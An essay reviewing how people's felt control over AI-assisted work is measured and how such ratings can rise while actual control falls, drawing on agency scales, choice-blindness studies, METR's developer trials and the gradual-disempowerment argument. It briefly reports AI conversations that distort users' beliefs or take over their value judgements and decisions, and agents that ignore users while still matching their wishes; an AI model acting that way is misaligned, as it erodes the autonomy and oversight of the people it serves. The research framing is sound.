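A recruiter might use an AI system that ranks 200 applicants and shows her five, from whom she picks one. She can sincerely agree that she is in full control of what she does and that the decision is in her hands. But the system largely determined who could get the job by leaving out the other 195. According to *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), keeping the final choice over whether to use something an AI has made does not by itself establish control over the action that follows.

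Questions about a particular task don't necessarily solve this problem. Polito and co-workers devised a Sense of Agency Rating Scale for hypnosis, and *Non-hierarchical Influence of Visual Form, Touch, and Position Cues* adapts it to other experiences. The recruiter could also agree with one of its statements, "I chose how to respond", since she chose how to respond to the five applicants she saw.

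Even a simple statement can be ambiguous. Grünbaum and Christensen (2020), in *Measures of agency*, discuss an experiment in which people rated "I was the one who produced the tone" from 0 to 100. The statement could be a factual claim, which can be wrong, or a description of an inner experience, which only the person can judge. A worker who rates "I was the one who wrote this report" at 70 might mean that she did most of the work, that she is fairly sure she wrote it, or that it felt mostly like her own.

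People also distinguish between kinds of control when they think about AI agents. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), participants judged separately how much work an AI should do, how closely people should stay involved, how far the AI should lead, and who should make the consequential decisions. Participants were stating preferences rather than describing work they had done, but a single question about "control" would probably merge all four judgments. Researchers have not settled on a better wording. *The development of a sense of control scale* notes that studies have measured the experience of control in very different ways, and very few have examined how to construct the scales.

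### Valid as a measure of what?

A rating can be a valid measure of felt control without being a valid measure of actual control. Grünbaum and Christensen explain that psychologists validate a measure by checking that it agrees with other measures of the same thing (convergent validity) and agrees much less with measures of unrelated things (discriminant validity). They also check whether it agrees with an independent standard (criterion validity). If a rating is meant to indicate human influence, that standard has to be actual control, and the rating should not rise merely because the work turned out well.

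The Sense of Agency Scale does reasonably well when compared with other questionnaires. Researchers often confuse people's belief in their own agency with their belief that they get what they want, and Tapal and colleagues wanted to separate the two. Scores correlated only moderately with measures of general self-efficacy (0.27 to 0.43 in absolute value) and with the belief that outside forces determine what happens to a person (about 0.34). When 91 people retook the scale two months later, their scores on its two parts, positive and negative agency, correlated with their earlier scores at 0.78 and 0.74.

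The correlations would not reveal a general decline, because they would be just as high if everybody's score fell by a point over the two months. Comparisons between questionnaires also do not show whether people who report more control actually have more.

Veillette, Ho and Nusbaum (2024), in *Metacognition bridges experiences and beliefs in sense of agency*, compared people's scores on the scale with how well they detected their own control. In the study, 195 people in the United States moved a computer mouse and said which of two moving dots they were influencing. On average, people identified the right dot three times out of four when they controlled only about 2 per cent of its path. Those who needed more control before they noticed it scored slightly higher on negative agency, but the correlation was only 0.19, so the two measures share about 3 per cent of their variation. The correlation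 with positive agency was zero, although people's answers on that part of the scale were less consistent, which may have hidden a link.

The dot task measures how well people detect their control, not how much control they have in daily life. The weak correlations therefore do not prove that the scale is a poor guide to people's influence, but they give no reason to use it to measure that influence.

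Even when people rate their control over a definite outcome in a single task, they may find the question strange and answer an easier one. Grünbaum and Christensen describe an experiment by Wenke and co-workers in which participants pressed keys that made coloured circles appear, then rated their control over each colour from 0 to 100. The ratings were close to 50, which may have meant "I don't know". They were about two points higher when a hidden prime had made the action easier to select. Participants may have felt more in control in those cases, but they may also have misjudged how often each colour appeared or meant "this feels nice".

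Grünbaum and Christensen object that researchers have nothing to check ratings of control against. An experimenter can check ratings of heaviness by using objects of known weight, but nobody can do the same with an inner feeling of control. The objection is less serious if the rating is an estimate of actual control, because an experimenter can set how much control people have and compare their ratings with it.

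### Ratings that rise while control falls

People may get it wrong in a way that makes automation look empowering. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a person's rating depends equally on their actual control and on how often they succeed, with all three measured from 0 to 1:

rating = 0.5 × actual control + 0.5 × success

This formula is not a published result, and the weights are invented. Imagine a charity worker who writes funding applications. When she works alone, her control over their content is 0.8 and her success rate is 0.4. An AI system then takes over much of the writing, which reduces her control to 0.5 and raises her success rate to 0.9.

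before: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6

after: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7

Her rating rises although she has lost more than a third of her control. To find out when this happens in general, let *w* be the weight of actual control and 1 − *w* the weight of success. If control falls by *c* and success rises by *s*, then:

change in rating = (1 − w) × s − w × c

The rating rises if (1 − w) × s is greater than w × c, or equivalently if:

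s / c > w / (1 − w)

With equal weights, the rating rises if success rises by more than control falls. More generally, it rises whenever *w* is less than s / (s + c). For the charity worker, this limit is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, so her rating would still rise if actual control made up 60 per cent of it. At 75 per cent, it would fall from 0.7 to 0.6.

Success cannot rise forever, so further automation should eventually lower the rating. Suppose a newer system reduces her control to 0.2 and raises her success slightly, to 0.95. Her rating, which had risen from 0.6 to 0.7, drops to 0.575. That is close to where it started, although her control has fallen by three-quarters. Ratings rose and fell in a similar way in experiments where participants received help they didn't notice.

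The formula leaves out the possibility that people discount success when they know a machine produced it. They probably do to some extent, but in one steering experiment ratings rose even though participants knew about the assistance.

### Errors in opposite directions

The outcome-density effect and unnoticed help can both raise ratings of control. A pleasant interaction might too, if people partly use the ratings to report how much they enjoyed it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence of this in *Who's in Charge?*. They searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked, for ones that could distort users' beliefs or lead users to hand over value judgements or personal decisions. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users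 had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

A thumbs-up shows approval rather than felt control, and Sharma and colleagues judged the potential for harm from transcripts, without knowing what happened to most users. But some people who sent messages written by the AI later regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". If researchers had asked these people how much control they had, their answers might have depended on whether they had come to regret the messages yet.

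Other influences lower ratings. People tend to underestimate their control over outcomes they don't want. They also feel less in control when a capable partner could act instead, and in the experiments with the on-screen partner Bobby that feeling was partly correct. But a robot lowered ratings and a mechanical pump did not, so an assistant with a name and a face might lower them more than an unobtrusive program that takes over just as much.

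These errors need not cancel out. Suppose half the workers in an organisation have built-in help that they hardly notice, and the other half have a named assistant that could take over but seldom does. The workers with the named assistant follow the same formula as the charity worker but subtract 0.2 from their rating because the assistant could have acted. The numbers are again invented:

| Arrangement | Actual control | Success | Rating |
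|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Built-in help | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Named assistant | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The workers with built-in help have less control but give higher ratings. Across both halves, actual control averages 0.60 and the rating averages 0.55. If the organisation later gives nine in ten workers the built-in help, average control falls to 0.52 but the average rating rises to 0.67, which is higher than it was before anyone used AI.

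The average rating in this example rose because more people worked with the system that inflates ratings, not because anyone changed how they judge their control. A larger survey would give the same wrong trend with a smaller margin of error. To detect the problem, researchers would at least have to report results separately for each way of working with AI.

### When people get used to having less control

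Even the same person may use a scale differently from one year to the next. "A lot of control" has no fixed meaning, so people may compare their situation with what they are used to. Suppose, again for illustration, that a worker rates her control from 0 to 10 and gives a 5 when it is what she has come to expect:

rating = 5 + 5 × (current control − usual control)

If a worker's control drops from 0.8 to 0.5, her rating drops from 5 to 3.5. Once she is used to 0.5, her rating returns to 5, although she has regained no control. A new colleague who never did the job without AI might give a 5 from the start.

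How much this happens with AI is unknown, but users' descriptions of their gains show how personal such standards can be. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and observation. One of them, a business owner, felt that AI had taken her from "60 percent" of her human potential to more than 80. Nobody else could check these figures or know whether another person's 80 percent meant the same.

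Participants with unpredictable lives and little support reported the largest gains in agency. They may actually have gained the most, since even imperfect advice can help someone who has nobody else to ask. But they may also have rated the same help more generously because they compared it with having no help.

Researchers could check for changing standards by asking people each year to rate the same imaginary cases, such as the recruiter with her five applicants, as well as their own work. If people rate the recruiter's control higher than respondents did a few years earlier, their standards have probably dropped. This would help researchers interpret the trend, although the ratings could still be wrong for the other reasons.

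### One person's task and everyone's influence

Interest in measuring human influence comes partly from concern about society as a whole. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden takeover by AI. People now influence these systems deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, but also because the systems depend on them. A government that needs its citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials has to take some account of what they want. If AI systems did most of this work and generated most of the revenue, the government would have less reason to consider its citizens' wishes.

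They call people disempowered when they are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". In the milder version of their scenario, the economy grows, crime falls and public services improve while people's influence shrinks. The charity worker's rating rose under the same conditions. If citizens judge their influence partly by how well things are going, a survey could show them feeling more in control while their actual influence declines.

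*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this account and a similar one, and notes that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. But even someone who doubts that people are losing influence would need a way to find out whether they are.

Control over one's own task also differs from people's joint influence, which is how much an outcome would have differed if people had acted differently together. In a vote won 600 to 400, no single voter could have changed the result, but the voters together decided it. If each voter correctly reported having had no control over the result, the average rating would be zero even though their joint influence was complete.

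The opposite can happen with AI. Suppose a thousand recruiters use the same ranking system, and it never shortlists anyone over 60. Each recruiter has a real choice between the five people on her shortlist and may rate her control highly, but no combination of these choices would get anyone over 60 a job. The recruiters could change this by looking beyond the shortlists, but a firm that reads every application may be slower than its competitors. Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of competitive pressure to make people hand over decisions even if they would collectively prefer to keep them. Each AI system might work "as requested locally" while people lose influence over the overall result.

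The chatbot users seemed to distinguish personal influence from influence over society. Beacock and colleagues report that users with greater personal agency rarely felt they had more power in society. One participant, an actor and writer, felt powerless about AI's effects on society and said, "I can't stop it." A survey should therefore ask separately about people's influence over their own work and over society.

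The answers about society would be no easier to interpret, though, because the actor may have had just as little influence over earlier technologies. The study also recruited only people who used AI every day, so it would have missed anyone who had stopped because AI made them feel less capable. Several of its authors worked for Google, which sells AI systems, but they warn that a psychological boost may not bring material benefits or lasting abilities.

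Kulveit and colleagues suggest other indicators, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and the share of popular content that people create. None of these depends on how much control anyone feels. But if a manager signs every decision that an AI proposes, it may be hard to say whether the manager or the AI mainly made them.

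### What ratings are still good for

Ratings of control can be quite accurate when people know who did what. They reflected people's actual contribution fairly well when Didion and colleagues had people instruct a computer, when students shared control of a cursor with a computer, and in the aircraft study.

These tasks were short, with few steps and a clear division of work. People who work with an AI system for an afternoon may not remember which ideas were theirs, and they may never have known what the system left out. But the experiments suggest that people can report their contribution reasonably well if they can see it and the question specifies the outcome, though ratings are least accurate when the machine's part is hidden.

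Felt control is also worth measuring for its own sake. *A German translation and validation of the sense of agency scale* links the sense of agency to feelings of responsibility and to well-being, and *Validation of the Italian Sense of Agency Scale* notes that it is positively related to health. These associations do not prove that feeling in control makes people healthier, since illness can also make people feel less in control. Still, an AI system that leaves staff feeling helpless is a problem for their employer, whether or not they have lost influence.

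Felt control may even affect how much actual control people have later. A supervisor who believes she can't change what a machine does may stop trying, even though the override would work. Her low rating would understate what she could do, but it would correctly indicate that she might not do it. A high rating can also indicate a risk, because someone who already feels in control has little reason to ask what the system doesn't show her.

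To learn how much influence people actually have, it is better to ask them about specific decisions than about control in general. The recruiter could say whether she saw any applicants outside the shortlist, whether she knew how the system had ranked them, and whether she had ever hired someone it had left out. She might misremember, but an employer that keeps records could check most of her answers, whereas it could not check a control rating of 7 out of 10 in the same way.

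## Testing reports of control against behaviour

Reports of control are easiest to check when people move a cursor, because a computer can combine their hand movements with other movements in any proportion.

### Noticing who moves the cursor

In *The effects of prediction errors and movement speed on pseudo-haptic sensations*, participants rated their agency much higher each time the computer gave them a larger share of control over a cursor. But even when they had full control, so only their hand moved the cursor, they gave lower ratings if it moved at a quarter of its full speed.

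In *Metacognition of agency across the lifespan*, Metcalfe, Eich and Castel (2010) interfered with players' control in the game of catching falling Xs. The computer sometimes added random noise to the cursor's movement, delayed the cursor by a quarter or half a second, or counted near misses as hits, which the researchers called "magic". After each 15-second trial, players rated their control and their performance separately.

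College students noticed all three kinds of interference. They also felt more in control with a delay, which follows a rule a player can learn, than with comparable noise. Older adults also noticed all three, but less clearly. Children aged eight to ten noticed the noise and the delay but took full credit for the "magic" hits.

A later version, in Metcalfe, Eich and Miele (2013), *Metacognition of agency*, varied the noise and the players' success independently. The Xs that players touched exploded either every time or three times in four. Players took the explosions into account when they judged their control, although Metcalfe and colleagues consider such outcomes uninformative about agency. They are uninformative about control over the cursor, but in one of the two experiments the players' goal was to explode the Xs, and players have less control over that when a quarter of their touches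 fail.

### Sensitivity and bias

In other experiments, participants give a yes-or-no answer, which is easier to score. Yon, Bunce and Press (2020), in *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur*, had 48 adults move one hand in a circle while special glasses hid it. On half of the 300 trials, a dot on the screen followed the hand. On the other half, it replayed a movement from an earlier trial. Participants knew that both kinds of trial were equally likely. They reported control on 88 per cent of the trials where they had it and on 36 per cent of those where they did not.

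These two percentages reflect both sensitivity to control and bias, which is how readily people report control in general. As with judgements about causes, d′ measures sensitivity, with correct reports of control as hits and mistaken ones as false alarms. Bias has its own index:

c = −[z(hits) + z(false alarms)] / 2

A negative *c* means that the person leans towards reporting control. Suppose three people do such a task and have control on half of the trials:

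| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | All trials on which they report control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0.0 | 50% |
| Ben | 98% | 50% | 2.1 | −1.0 | 74% |
| Cleo | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0.0 | 50% |

Ana and Ben are about equally sensitive, but Ben claims control much more readily. Ana and Cleo both report control half the time, which is the correct proportion, yet Cleo makes about twice as many mistakes. A survey of only how often they felt in control would show no difference between Ana and Cleo. Researchers could adjust for a steady bias like Ben's, but they could not recover differences that Cleo never noticed.

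Participants in Yon and colleagues' study were biased towards reporting control, possibly because of chance matches between movements rather than an inflated view of their abilities. All the movements were similar circles, so a replayed movement sometimes resembled the participant's own, and participants claimed control more often when the match was closer. A model based only on these matches explained about two-thirds of the variation in bias between people, and adding a general readiness to claim control hardly improved it. In another simulation, however, sensitivity to matches produced less than a third of the actual bias, so chance matches may be only part of the explanation.

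Such coincidences should be common with a capable AI agent, which often does what its user would have asked for. A user who gets what she wanted has some reason to think she caused it, even if the agent ignored her.

People who supervise machines also need to notice when they lose control. In *Individual Differences in Sensitivity to Visuomotor Discrepancies*, Dewey and Mueller (2019) asked students to keep a cursor on a moving target and press the space bar as soon as the cursor stopped responding. Their reaction times did not correlate significantly with higher-level personality traits, so a personality questionnaire is unlikely to identify who notices a loss of control quickly. Noticing a gain in control may be a different skill, since *Perception and control* found that noticing gains and noticing losses relate differently to how people learn movements.

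In all these tasks, people can constantly compare their movements with what happens on the screen, but someone who delegates an afternoon's work has no similar comparison to make.

### Defending a choice one did not make

Choice-blindness experiments test whether people notice when they are given something they did not choose. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive in each pair. After some choices, the experimenter handed them the photograph and asked for their reasons. On three trials, he used a hidden second card to hand them the face they had rejected.

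Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13 per cent) at the time, and at most 26 per cent including those they mentioned afterwards. They did no better when the two faces looked less alike. They defended the wrong face as confidently and in as much detail as a face they had chosen, and some gave reasons that applied only to the wrong one.

Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that interviews after the experiment ruled out the possibility that some participants noticed but were too polite to say so. However, the interviews also depended on people's willingness to speak up. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* says the effect remains when researchers take attention, engagement and social effects into account.

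Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the experiment with text written by AI. Fifty people recruited online read pairs of AI answers, chose the better one in each pair and explained why. On four of each person's trials, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected and labelled it as their choice. Participants did not report 91 per cent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none.

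That figure probably understates how much they noticed. Twenty participants showed some awareness of the swaps, including nine who reported nothing during the task but described the manipulation afterwards. Many may also have had no strong preference to begin with. Participants' choices agreed with existing ratings of the same answers only 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

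Neither experiment asked people how much control they felt, but both weaken a common kind of evidence for control, namely that the user approved the result and could explain why. Someone who praises an agent's report may have taken her reasons from the report itself.

### Estimating a difference nobody saw

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, compared how much software developers thought AI sped up their work with the effect it measured. In early 2025, 16 experienced developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. According to METR (2026), the tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent).

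That result came from tools that are now out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI (between 38 per cent less and 9 per cent more), and new recruits took an estimated 4 per cent less (between 15 per cent less and 9 per cent more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason.

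In a survey by METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown. The trial measured speed rather than value and had different participants, so it does not prove these estimates wrong. But METR's staff, who probably had the earlier trial in mind, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

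These studies concern speed, which doesn't show how much a developer decided. But estimating how long work would have taken without AI is similar to estimating how different it would be without one's own input, because both require imagining a version of the work that nobody saw. The developers in the first trial misjudged the time even though they had done similar tasks with and without AI. People who delegate work to an agent rarely have such a comparison to help them judge their own influence.

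### Judging conversations from outside

Researchers can also examine what users did instead of relying on their accounts. Sharma and colleagues studied disempowerment in conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They used one version of Claude to filter out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and another to rate the rest from "none" to "severe" for each of three risks: distorted beliefs, delegated value judgements and delegated personal decisions.

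More than 95 per cent of the ratings in a validation set were within one level of a human's rating. This is a lenient test on a scale with only four levels, because a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

They compared users' approval with signs of how the conversations had affected them. The share of thumbs-up ratings was higher than average for conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and much lower for those in which they seemed to have acted or judged against their own values. Users in the second group often expressed regret, so approval seems to fall once people recognise a problem. But raters also used regret to identify these cases, which makes the low approval less surprising. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated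 a different answer.

An outside rating also does not measure actual control. Sharma and colleagues ask whether people's beliefs are accurate and whether their judgements and actions fit their values. A user who asks Claude to write a message to her partner may have dictated every point or none. Even if the transcript shows how much she dictated, it does not show what she would have sent without Claude.

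### Withholding an instruction

A randomised test could measure the difference an instruction makes. Suppose an office manager orders supplies through an AI agent. For each of 200 orders, she names the item and requests delivery by Friday, recycled packaging and a local supplier. The computer sends the agent both the item and her requests for a random half of the orders, and only the item for the rest. Neither she nor the colleague who checks the results knows which requests were passed on. After each order, she rates her control over each feature from 0 to 100.

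The influence of her wishes on each feature is its ΔP, the difference between the two halves. The results, which are invented, might be:

| Feature | Agent received her wishes | Agent did not | Difference | Her average control rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery by Friday | 95% | 90% | 5 points | 85 |
| Recycled packaging | 80% | 20% | 60 points | 70 |
| Local supplier | 30% | 10% | 20 points | 25 |

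Her ratings reflect how often she got what she wanted rather than how much her wishes contributed. She gives delivery the highest rating, although her wishes made the least difference there. The standard errors are about 4 to 6 points, so the difference for delivery could easily be due to chance, but the difference for packaging is unlikely to be.

The orders that arrived in recycled packaging allow a further check. The agent had received her wishes for 80 of them but not for the other 20. If she rates her control over the packaging equally highly in both groups, she cannot tell when her wishes reached the agent.

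However, her high rating for delivery may be justified, because although the agent usually delivers by Friday anyway, it might have followed a different instruction. To test this, the researchers could sometimes replace "by Friday" with "not before next Monday". If only 3 per cent of those orders arrived by Friday, the difference would be 95 − 3 = 92 points, close to her rating of 85. Changing the instruction in this way measures how far she could have steered the agent, whereas withholding it measures the difference it made. The rating question has to make clear which of these it is about.

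*The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) is a partial precedent. It compared people's own choices with those of a generic AI agent and of an agent given a 20-line summary based on the person's ChatGPT history. But it measured how distinctive and varied the choices were, not how much control people thought they had.

The main drawback of the test is that fewer orders are handled as the manager wishes. Withholding the manager's wishes from 100 orders means about 60 fewer deliveries in recycled packaging. Withholding them from only 20 orders would reduce the loss to 12, but the standard error for packaging would rise from about 6 percentage points to 9.

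For drafts and plans, the agent could do every task with and without the user's instruction and show her only the version made with it. She would lose nothing, but the researchers would have to allow for the agent's inconsistency. If two runs with the same instruction recommend different suppliers 30 per cent of the time, and runs with and without it differ 45 per cent of the time, only the extra 15 points can be due to the instruction. This method also does not measure any influence she has later, when she checks and corrects the work.

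Participants would have to agree beforehand that the computer might withhold or change their instructions, and knowing this could make them check the results more carefully than usual. Johansson and colleagues similarly found that people became suspicious once they had noticed a swap. Participants might also keep important work out of the test, as METR's developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Researchers could not responsibly withhold an instruction such as "do not send this to the client" from an agent that could really send it, so they could test such instructions only in a simulation, where users might take less care over what they ask for.
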